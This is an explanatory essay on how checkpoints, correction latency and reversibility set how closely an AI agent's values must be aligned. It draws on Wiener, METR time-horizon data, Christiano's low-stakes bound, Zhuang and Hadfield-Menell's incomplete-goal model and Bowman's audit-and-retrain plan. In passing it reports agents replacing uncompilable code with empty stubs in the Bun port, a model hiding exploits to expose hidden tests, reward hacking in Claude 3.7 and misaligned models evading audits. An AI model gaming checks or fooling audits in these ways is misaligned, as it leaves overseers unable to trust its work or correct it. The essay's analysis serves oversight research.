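# Correction frequency, reversibility and how precisely an AI agent's values must be aligned

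## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, with limited supervision. The people it acts for, its principals, cannot tell it everything they want, so some of its choices will differ from the ones they would have made. One view is that how much difference they can tolerate depends on how many consequential, hard-to-reverse actions the agent takes before a human next has a chance to correct it. On this view, the more such actions it takes, the more closely its values must match those of its principals.

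The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated an early form of this idea in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

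One of Wiener's two reasons for thinking that intervention would often fail is that people are slow. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can stop the car. People can also be slow to understand what a machine is doing. A machine can therefore escape its operators' control without being cleverer than they are, because if they understand its actions only afterwards, their criticism comes too late to matter.

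His other reason concerns information. People act on feedback, and without it the power to act is of little use. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory was slow enough for him to stop it on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

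Wiener's conditional covers only the case where people cannot intervene. It does not imply that a roughly specified purpose is good enough when they can. The modern claim adds this and treats both the ability to intervene and the precision required as matters of degree, across the range from a machine that nobody can stop to one that asks before each move. The addition needs its own argument, because the ability to intervene helps only if somebody notices the mistake and can still undo it.

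### Checkpoints, latency and reversibility

A checkpoint is a point at which a human can inspect, approve, redirect or stop the system before it continues. Correction frequency is how often checkpoints occur, counted in the system's actions rather than in hours because, as Wiener remarked, man and machine work on different time scales. For example, if a bookkeeping agent pays 200 invoices a day and a manager reviews the ledger every evening, there is one checkpoint per 200 actions. If the agent becomes twice as fast and the manager still reviews the ledger once a day, there is one checkpoint per 400 actions, so the correction frequency has halved.

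Correction latency is the number of actions an agent takes between a mistake and the change that stops it recurring. Suppose an agent pays a duplicate bill at Monday's fiftieth invoice. The manager notices that evening but doesn't change the agent's instructions until Tuesday evening, 350 invoices after the mistake. The harm from the delay depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent misread a digit, it made a slip, a one-off error independent of its others, and the delay does little harm. If it generally puts prompt payment ahead of checking for duplicates, it has a systematic value error, a wrong preference that produces the same mistake whenever the occasion arises, and it will have paid every duplicate among those 350 invoices.

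Only consequential actions need counting, meaning those whose failure would do someone more than trivial harm. An action is reversible if somebody can still undo its effects, without unacceptable effort or loss, when the mistake is noticed. Reversibility therefore depends on the checkpoints. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The purchase would have counted as reversible if the user had checked the order while a refund was still available.

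Humans can correct an agent's action before, during or after it. Action approval means that a human permits a particular action before the agent carries it out. Interruptibility means that a human can halt the system mid-task without causing further harm. Rollback restores an earlier state afterwards. All three work better if the system has some corrigibility, a disposition to accept and assist correction, including being shut down.

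### Three meanings of alignment precision

Alignment precision is how closely a system's choices match what its principals want. The phrase can mean an error rate, an amount of information or behaviour in rare cases, and a system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The **error rate** is the share of an agent's decisions that go against what its principals want. Counting these decisions requires a test for each one. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction (and not, say, one planted in a web page), has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be read as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful attempt can pass this test, so the error rate leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call failure. It also gives a misplaced file the same weight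 as a misdirected payment, so the claim also needs the notion of a consequential action.

**Information.** Here precision is the number of bits about the principals' wishes that the agent's goal has to contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe those wishes by a true reward function R, which scores every possible outcome. The agent never receives R. It maximises a proxy objective P, an incomplete or approximate goal that might consist of the number of software tests passed or a model fitted to human choices. The mutual information I(R; P) measures how much P reveals about R. If a designer conveys the goal in a message of k bits, then

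k ≥ I(R; P),

so a goal that has to carry a great deal about R needs at least that long a message, or that large a set of human judgements.

Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome is the whole future course of prompts, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of safe ones. These figures are rough illustrations, and the theorem behind them assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising across similar outcomes would not solve the designer's problem, though they show this only for a simplified case. They also note that designers can typically patch a goal against a particular failure once they have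 identified it. Checkpoints therefore let the principals provide some of the information after seeing what the agent does, instead of all of it in advance.

An agent can have a low error rate and still behave terribly in some unusual situation. Suppose two systems each err once in a thousand queries on average. System A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erring on any query, so its errors are slips. System B has a systematic value error: it always errs on one kind of query, which makes up a thousandth of the total, and never errs on the rest. If that kind of query becomes common, B's error rate rises with it.

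Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give this meaning exact measures. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The worst-query risk is the largest p among n queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

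A and B have the same expected aggregate risk over fresh random queries. But A's worst-query risk is 0.001, while B's is 1 if the sample contains a query of the bad kind.

Evaluations can easily miss this, because developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the risk at larger numbers of queries. They measured p for each query in a small set, converted it to a score, fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to a related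 quantity, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold. This equals one minus the nth power of the chance that a single query does not exceed it.

Both methods use queries the developers have already sampled. They can detect a failure that has a small probability on tested queries, but they provide much less information about a system like B. About nine times in ten, a hundred tests of B would include no query of the bad kind, and p would be zero for every query tested.

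### What lengthens the interval between checkpoints

Shavit and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree and divide it into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Answering analytical questions about law and programming takes more of it than sorting texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system can succeed, so an expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, which a human customer-service worker still does better than a rule-based program. Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more of it than one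 that needs a driver throughout.

Only independent execution concerns the interval between checkpoints. A system could have a great deal of the other components, enough to answer the hardest legal questions in unfamiliar fields and on strange facts, and still take only one action per checkpoint because a lawyer reads each answer before anything happens. A simple program that pays every invoice on arrival has very little of the other components but may run unattended for months.

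The other components affect the interval between reviews indirectly. Shavit and colleagues count long time horizons as part of environmental complexity, and a longer task gives a system more chances to act between reviews. An owner may also watch a capable system less. Still, somebody usually decides how long a system actually works alone, whereas how long it could do so is a property of the system.

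### Thousands of commits and one bank transfer

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acquired it in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. In the busiest hour the agents made 695 commits, more than one engineer could have approved individually. Other Claude instances reviewed the changes, while Sumner watched the process, read outputs and altered the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

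About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discard uncommitted work, and they interfered with each other. Sumner had those commands banned. Later he wanted every component to compile, and agents responded by replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. They were pursuing a textbook proxy objective, code that compiled instead of code that worked. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. That was a long correction latency, because at that week's pace the agents could make hundreds of commits in a few hours. But all the commits were on a separate branch under version control, which keeps earlier states of the code so that people can return to them.

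Sumner merged the port into the main code on 14 May, after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms, but held back the versioned release. He lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic and is describing its model's work on its own product, and the figure covers only the faults that people have found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to the port in June. Willison (2026), a software developer, independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Once the port was running on customers' machines, version control could still restore the old code, but it could not undo a crash that a customer had already suffered.

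An agent that makes one large bank transfer is a contrasting case. Shavit and colleagues use an irreversible large financial transaction as their example of a decision that may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of getting it wrong. The claim concerns only consequential actions that nobody can reverse, and the port contained hardly any before the merge, though by a simple count of actions it would seem thousands of times riskier than the transfer. The port's main unrecoverable cost was computing, around 165,000 dollars at the rates outside customers pay. The transfer is a single irreversible action, but it may account for the whole loss. It also shows that the timing of checkpoints matters. A review the next morning may find the wrong account number but recover nothing, whereas a minute's check before the transfer would have been enough.

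### Two uses of the claim

Developers can use the claim to set a standard for a system when its job determines how much autonomy it must have. A program that has to brake a car, for example, cannot wait for permission, so its developers must ask how precisely its values need to be aligned for the actions it will take alone, and whether they can achieve that precision.

The claim can also be used to set a limit on autonomy. A company that deploys somebody else's model has little control over the model's values, but it can decide how many actions pass between checkpoints and which ones need approval. Wiener's conditional already implies that people who are not sure of the purpose they have put into a machine should keep the power to interfere with it.

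The second use depends more on measurement. A developer can set a target without knowing how close any existing model comes to it, but a deployer who lengthens the interval because a model is precise enough has to know how precise it is, in whichever of the three meanings matters for the job. A good average error rate is not enough if the danger lies in rare cases. Shavit and colleagues considered methods for evaluating agents immature when they wrote, and suggested that deployers and users might meanwhile have to rely more on other measures, such as human approval for high-stakes actions.

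## The case that fewer unchecked, irreversible actions allow less precise values

People routinely delegate work to others whose values they know only roughly. A firm may let a new bookkeeper draft payments in her first week but wait a year before letting her send them, because a manager can correct a bad draft and often can't recover a bad payment.

The informal case for the claim applies this reasoning to AI agents. An agent's values do harm only through its actions, and an action does lasting harm only if nobody prevents or undoes it in time. If an agent only produces drafts, its values can therefore be somewhat wrong and its principals will lose little more than the time they spend on corrections. If an agent sends payments unsupervised, its values have to be much closer to what its principals want.

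Getting the values right beforehand may also be impossible. Principals often don't know what they want until a case forces them to decide, and some faults in a goal become visible only when an agent acts on it, as Sumner found with the empty stand-ins in the Bun port.

### A counting model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the quantities trade off. Let n be the number of actions an agent takes between checkpoints and q the share of them that are irreversible. Let ε be the chance that the agent gets any one of those irreversible actions wrong, and L the loss from each such error. Alignment precision here means an error rate, ε. The expected irreversible loss between checkpoints is then

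nqεL.

If the principals will accept an expected loss of at most B, they can tolerate

ε ≤ B / (nqL).

Doubling the number of actions, the irreversible share or the loss per error halves the tolerable error rate. The model leaves out the effort of repairing reversible errors and treats every irreversible error as equally bad. One bank transfer that could lose 8L counts as much as eight that could lose L each.

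Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions between checkpoints and 0.8 per cent of them, or eight, are irreversible. Its principals will accept a 1 per cent chance that any of the eight goes wrong. If each goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance that none does is (1 − ε)⁸. Setting this to 0.99 gives an ε of about 0.13 per cent, or one error in roughly 800 irreversible actions. If all 1,000 actions were irreversible, the agent could err only about once in 100,000 actions.

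Now suppose that a human must approve each of the eight actions in advance and catches 90 per cent of the errors, a rate that is assumed rather than measured. Only a tenth of the agent's errors get through, so its own error rate can be as high as about 1.3 per cent without increasing the risk. The human reads eight requests instead of 1,000, provided somebody can identify the eight beforehand.

Approval also makes the standard easier to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is no higher than 0.13 per cent, a tester would need to see about 2,400 irreversible actions in a row without an error. If eight in every thousand actions are irreversible, the tester would have to watch the agent take some 300,000 actions. A standard of 1.3 per cent would require about 30,000 actions.

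### Slips and frequent review

If the agent's errors are slips, reviewing its work ten times as often does not let it be ten times less precise, although the formula seems to imply that it would. When a manager reviews the work every 100 actions instead of every 1,000, n and the expected loss between reviews both fall to a tenth, but the same job now has ten intervals instead of one. The expected loss over the whole job is still 8εL, and the chance of finishing it without an irreversible error is still (1 − ε)⁸. The manager will learn sooner that the agent has paid a fraudster, but will not get the money back.

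More frequent review does help with slips if it catches some of them while they can still be undone. Suppose a supplier will refund a payment until the agent has taken 100 more actions. With a single review after 1,000 actions, the manager catches a mistaken payment in time only if it falls among the last 100. With a review every 100 actions, she always does. More frequent review therefore lowers q in the model, because fewer actions count as irreversible. For actions that remain irreversible however soon she looks, she can only prevent some of the errors by requiring prior approval, use an agent with a lower ε, or change the job so that the agent takes fewer such actions.

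### Systematic value errors

Frequent review helps much more when the value error is systematic. Suppose an agent has a flaw that makes it mishandle every irreversible action. With one review at the end of 1,000 actions, it causes about eight irreversible harms. With a review every 100 actions, the manager finds and corrects the flaw at the first review after it causes harm. An interval of 100 actions contains 0.8 irreversible actions on average, and intervals with at least one average about 1.45. So the agent usually causes one or two harms instead of eight. If the correction takes another 100 actions to arrive, the average rises to a little over two.

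Two agents with the same average error rate can therefore need very different supervision. Over a thousand jobs of this size, an agent that slips on 0.13 per cent of its irreversible actions causes about ten irreversible harms, however often anyone reviews it. An agent with a 0.13 per cent chance of having the flaw on each job also causes about ten if a manager reviews each job only at the end, but fewer than two if she reviews every 100 actions.

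In this example, frequent review still doesn't prevent the first harm. That doesn't matter much if the losses are moderate and add up, as with duplicate payments. But if a single error could ruin the principals, preventing a repeat helps them little.

The manager may be able to prevent the first harm if the flaw also appears in reversible actions, which make up 992 of every 1,000. An agent that puts speed ahead of checking for duplicates may reveal this priority in draft entries before it ever sends a payment. The chance that an irreversible action comes up before the first review is about 55 per cent if the review comes after 100 actions, and about 15 per cent if it comes after 20. Early and frequent checkpoints can let the principals learn about an agent's values from mistakes that do little harm. This is the best argument for the claim, but it depends on the flaw appearing in harmless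 actions and on somebody recognising it there.

### Half-lives and independent errors

The figure of 0.13 per cent depends on the assumption that errors are independent. The best data on how an agent's errors accumulate come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR gives agents software tasks, estimates how long skilled humans take to do them, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

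In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that an even simpler curve fits these data about as well. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, so the agent's success rate has a half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent has to get right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

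This is the counting model with minutes of human work in place of irreversible actions. The length of task that an agent can complete with probability p is

ln p / ln 0.5

times its 50 per cent horizon. That comes to about a third for an 80 per cent chance of success, 1/70 for 99 per cent and 1/700 for 99.9 per cent. By the same formula, an agent that can take eight irreversible actions with a 99 per cent chance of no error has a half-life of about 550 such actions.

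When Ord wrote, the 50 per cent horizon was doubling every seven months. At that rate, he calculated, the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap is about two years. A developer who can catch errors at checkpoints may not have to wait for 99 per cent reliability.

The measured gap between the two horizons is often larger than a constant failure rate would produce. A constant rate would make a model's 80 per cent horizon about three times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the subject, found that it was four to six times shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes when METR first measured it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's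 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025). The model's 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, while a constant failure rate would have made it about an hour and a half.

More recent figures are less exact, because the tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), gives about 16 hours as the new 50 per cent figure, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reads the model's 80 per cent horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours. Those figures would make the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon about a quarter.

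In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

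### Do the errors thin out?

Ord has since dropped the assumption that the risk of failure is constant. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the risk rises or falls as a task goes on. A value of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower value means it falls. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that the value was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6.

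If the risk of failure falls during a long unsupervised run, high reliability is harder to reach for a given 50 per cent horizon. With a constant risk, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon is about 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99 per cent horizon about twenty times higher. Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

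Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves can't establish whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a high constant risk per minute and the other half a low constant risk. Few long high-risk tasks succeed, so most successes at that length are on low-risk tasks. The combined curve then makes the risk appear to fall, although it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that tasks with different constant risks could produce any curve of METR's kind that is no steeper than a certain slope. Tasks whose risk rises over time could also produce it.

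Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the risk of failure is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task expose an agent to as much risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the agent is as likely to succeed twice at the first as once at the second. If the risk rises during a task, two successes at the one-hour task are more likely than one success at the two-hour task.

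Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and it did not show a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results were evidence against a falling risk. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Even if the assumptions hold, a rising risk could mean that mistakes compound, or only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans.

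Repeated attempts at the same task show that an agent's failures are not independent. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of the sets. In an example from METR, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

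Clustering of this kind does not change the expected loss in the counting model, because expected losses add up whether or not the errors are independent. It does change the chance of at least one error, so the 0.13 per cent should not be taken as exact. Clustering also makes review more useful. If an agent fails at one kind of task every time, its principals can learn from a single failure to stop giving it such tasks, whereas a single random failure gives them little to act on.

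### Competence and values

These horizons can't be used to estimate ε in the counting model, because they measure competence, not values. An agent may want exactly what its principals want and be unable to debug a program, or it may solve every task in METR's suite and be willing to delete a customer's data to do it. The horizons don't count actions either. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human takes, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions. The half-life analysis is therefore relevant to the form of the counting model, meaning how errors add up over a long piece of work, but not to the value of ε.

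In a recent evaluation, METR (2026) could not separate a model's skill from errors in its values. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In some cases the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A model that finds and exploits a bug in a test shows considerable skill, but it pursues a proxy objective, passing the test, instead of the task. If it does so whenever it gets the chance, it has a systematic value error.

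Even as measures of competence, the horizons probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. A deployer who based the interval between checkpoints on a model's benchmark results could easily make it too long.

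### Bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, applies the same reasoning to model development. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. He proposes that developers try to align models with existing methods, expect that the attempt may fail, and focus on detecting failures.

In his plan, developers fine-tune a pretrained model to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it using many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once a model appears well aligned, they release it but keep monitoring it, and they look for causes again if serious warning signs appear.

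The audits serve as checkpoints and the rewinding as a rollback. Both target systematic value errors, because retraining a model doesn't undo a slip it has already made. Under this plan, the first attempt can be quite imprecise, because a developer can discard a badly trained model before it does anything irreversible.

Bowman's main condition is that if an early AGI system (one about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields) is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique can reveal this before the harm occurs. Alignment must also be achievable with roughly the methods developers already have, or the cycle of auditing and retraining might never end. And a model that finally passes the audits must very probably be aligned. Bowman says he is not certain that this will hold, and he notes that developers will need enough time to retrain, which competition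 may not allow.

He doesn't think any single test would be good enough, but he expects half a dozen well-made ones to suffice. If six tests were independent, each could miss 46 per cent of misaligned models and together they would miss only 1 per cent. A model that was trying to evade the tests might fool several of them in the same way, and together they would then miss far more than 1 per cent.

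The main objection, which Bowman raises himself, is that repeated retraining selects for models that pass the audits. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and 1 per cent of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, developers need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If 99 per cent of attempts produce a misaligned model, they need about 50, and the model that passes has about a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. A developer who succeeds after dozens of failures should therefore trust the model much less than one who succeeds on the second attempt.

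The calculation assumes that retraining doesn't make misaligned models better at passing the tests. If developers remove a symptom but leave its cause, the share of misaligned models that pass will rise with each round, so Bowman wants developers to look for the cause first. He thinks developers with excellent versions of all his tests could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without seriously weakening the tests, but with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

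In his one example from practice, Anthropic tested unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 and found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Changes to the training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. He limits the plan to systems of roughly human ability because he expects detection and retraining to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people do.

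## Formal results that link correction, recoverability and tolerable error

In the counting model, an agent's error rate is fixed. Several mathematical results instead describe systems that learn from correction, so that some errors become rarer over time. These results cover problems as different as retraining a deployed model and copying an expert driver, but in all of them the total harm depends on when correction arrives and how much of the damage from a mistake remains afterwards.

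Most of these results measure harm as regret, the amount by which a system does worse than a reference such as an aligned model or a human expert. They also state their bounds in O(·) notation, which shows how a quantity grows but leaves out constant factors, so the bounds can't be used to calculate how large the harm will be.

### Retraining when no single decision matters much

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a simplified version of the alignment problem in which each decision has low stakes. He meant that people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, but do care about its average behaviour over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

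Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any one of them can cost. Let k be the correction latency, here the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal was to keep the total loss, compared with a model that was aligned throughout, within

O(ρk√T).

If an agent rules on 10,000 refund claims and each bad ruling costs at most 100 dollars, a total of one million dollars is at stake. Leaving out constants, the bound is 500,000 dollars with a latency of 50 rulings and 50,000 dollars with a latency of five.

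The bound is k/√T as a share of everything at stake. It is useless once the latency reaches √T, which is 100 rulings in this case, because the agent can't lose more than everything. The share shrinks as the agent handles more claims, so with a latency of 50 it falls from half in this case to 5 per cent over a million claims.

Reversibility enters through the definition of ρ. Christiano compares two possible decisions at the same moment and supposes that the system makes only aligned decisions from then on. The difference in value between them is the harm that later good behaviour can't repair. A misfiled document does almost no harm on this measure, because an aligned system would refile it. A payment to a fraudster costs the full amount. A decision that let the system corrupt its own training would do enormous harm, so a system that could make one would not be in a low-stakes setting.

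The argument for the bound starts with two runs. In the first, the aligned model makes every decision. In the second, the actual system makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the rest. The values of these runs differ by at most ρ. In each later run, the actual system makes one more decision before the aligned model takes over, until it makes all T decisions. Its total loss is the sum of the T differences between consecutive runs.

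The second step uses a standard result about online learning. If a system adjusts itself a little after each decision to reduce its loss, and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point), its regret over T decisions grows only as √T. The average shortfall per decision therefore shrinks towards zero. Retraining will correct the system's values before the losses become large, even if those values start out badly wrong or go wrong again on new kinds of cases that nobody foresaw.

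The argument assumes that developers can compute the true value of each decision and so have a perfectly good objective to train on. Christiano made this assumption deliberately, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing sudden disasters. He argued that in a low-stakes setting, finding a good objective is most of what remains. But if developers train on a proxy objective, a shorter latency only makes the system converge on the proxy sooner. He also warned that harm could still build up through many small decisions that people don't understand.

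The proof also fails for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Christiano still expected something like the bound to hold for them if training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. He called this argument heuristic, and it assumes much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

Even in the convex case, the bound probably exaggerates the importance of latency. Developers could run k copies of the model in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy's regret would be about ρ√(T/k), for a total of about ρ√(kT). For the refund agent, that is about $71,000 at a latency of 50 and $22,000 at a latency of five. Cutting the latency to a tenth therefore cuts this bound to about a third, rather than a tenth.

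### Updating an incomplete goal

Principals rarely have the complete objective that Christiano assumed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effects of a goal that leaves out some of the things a person cares about, and the conditions under which regular updates to the goal can make up for the omission.

One model describes the world by L attributes. A person wants more of each, but a resource limit prevents all of them from rising together. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes (J < L) and keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

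If the robot eventually settles on one state of the world, every attribute omitted from its goal ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the goal. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard.

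Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that nothing can fall below zero. If the system raises the first pair equally and takes equally from the second, it passes through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
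| Gains used up | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete goal works well for the designers for a long time. The damage comes late, and the last stage is the most wasteful, when the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by 0.14.

In this version the loss stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's welfare can fall below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as that level must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for any incomplete goal that rewards more of each attribute it mentions,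 and for any method the robot uses to pursue it.

The model then lets the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either switch the robot off, leave its goal unchanged or give it a new one. These reviews alone don't guarantee that the person avoids a loss, because before the first one the robot might destroy a vast amount of an attribute its goal omits for a tiny gain in one its goal includes. The only way to guarantee no loss from such a robot is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

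The guarantee therefore requires an "efficient" robot, which takes from omitted attributes only when this serves the attributes in its goal. It also requires the person to put the right attributes in the goal. These are the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, strictly higher than those of all the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is a half at level 1 and a fourteenth at level 7. The goal must also score its attributes as the person would with the omitted attributes held at their current levels. Under these conditions, anything the robot does to raise its score within some neighbourhood of the current state also raises the true value, because it moves resources to where they add more value.

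The person has to return before the robot leaves that neighbourhood. If the robot changes the world at a speed below v, and every state within a distance r of the current one lies inside the neighbourhood, an interval δ between updates is short enough when

δ ≤ r/v.

If r is 2 units and the robot moves at most 0.1 units a day, the person can wait 20 days. If the robot is ten times as fast, she can wait only two days.

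In the recommender example, the designers' original goal is right at first, because revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities. With frequent enough reviews, the designers can stop the system when all four attributes are at 5, where their sensitivities are equal and the true value is at its maximum of 20.

The method doesn't always get that far, because it guarantees no further improvement once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If three attributes stood at 3 and the fourth at about 8.5, the true value would be about 17.5, and a two-attribute goal would not be guaranteed to raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can still reach the best state if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the person repeatedly gives it the most and the least sensitive attributes to trade against each other. From the original starting point, trading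 revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Trading engagement against well-being then brings the total to 20. They concede that building a robot that leaves a large and unknown set of attributes alone is difficult.

Frequent updates therefore allow a shorter goal, but the person has to observe the state of the world and compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those she left out. She must also know how far the robot can go before her ranking stops being valid, and the robot must not interfere with her updates. The designers left community well-being out of the goal because they could hardly measure it, yet they have to notice when it has fallen so low that the goal should include it.

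### Copying an expert

Systems that learn by imitation train on the situations an expert gets into, but their own mistakes then take them into situations the expert didn't get into. For example, a system that learns to drive by watching someone keep to the middle of the road never sees how to get back from the verge.

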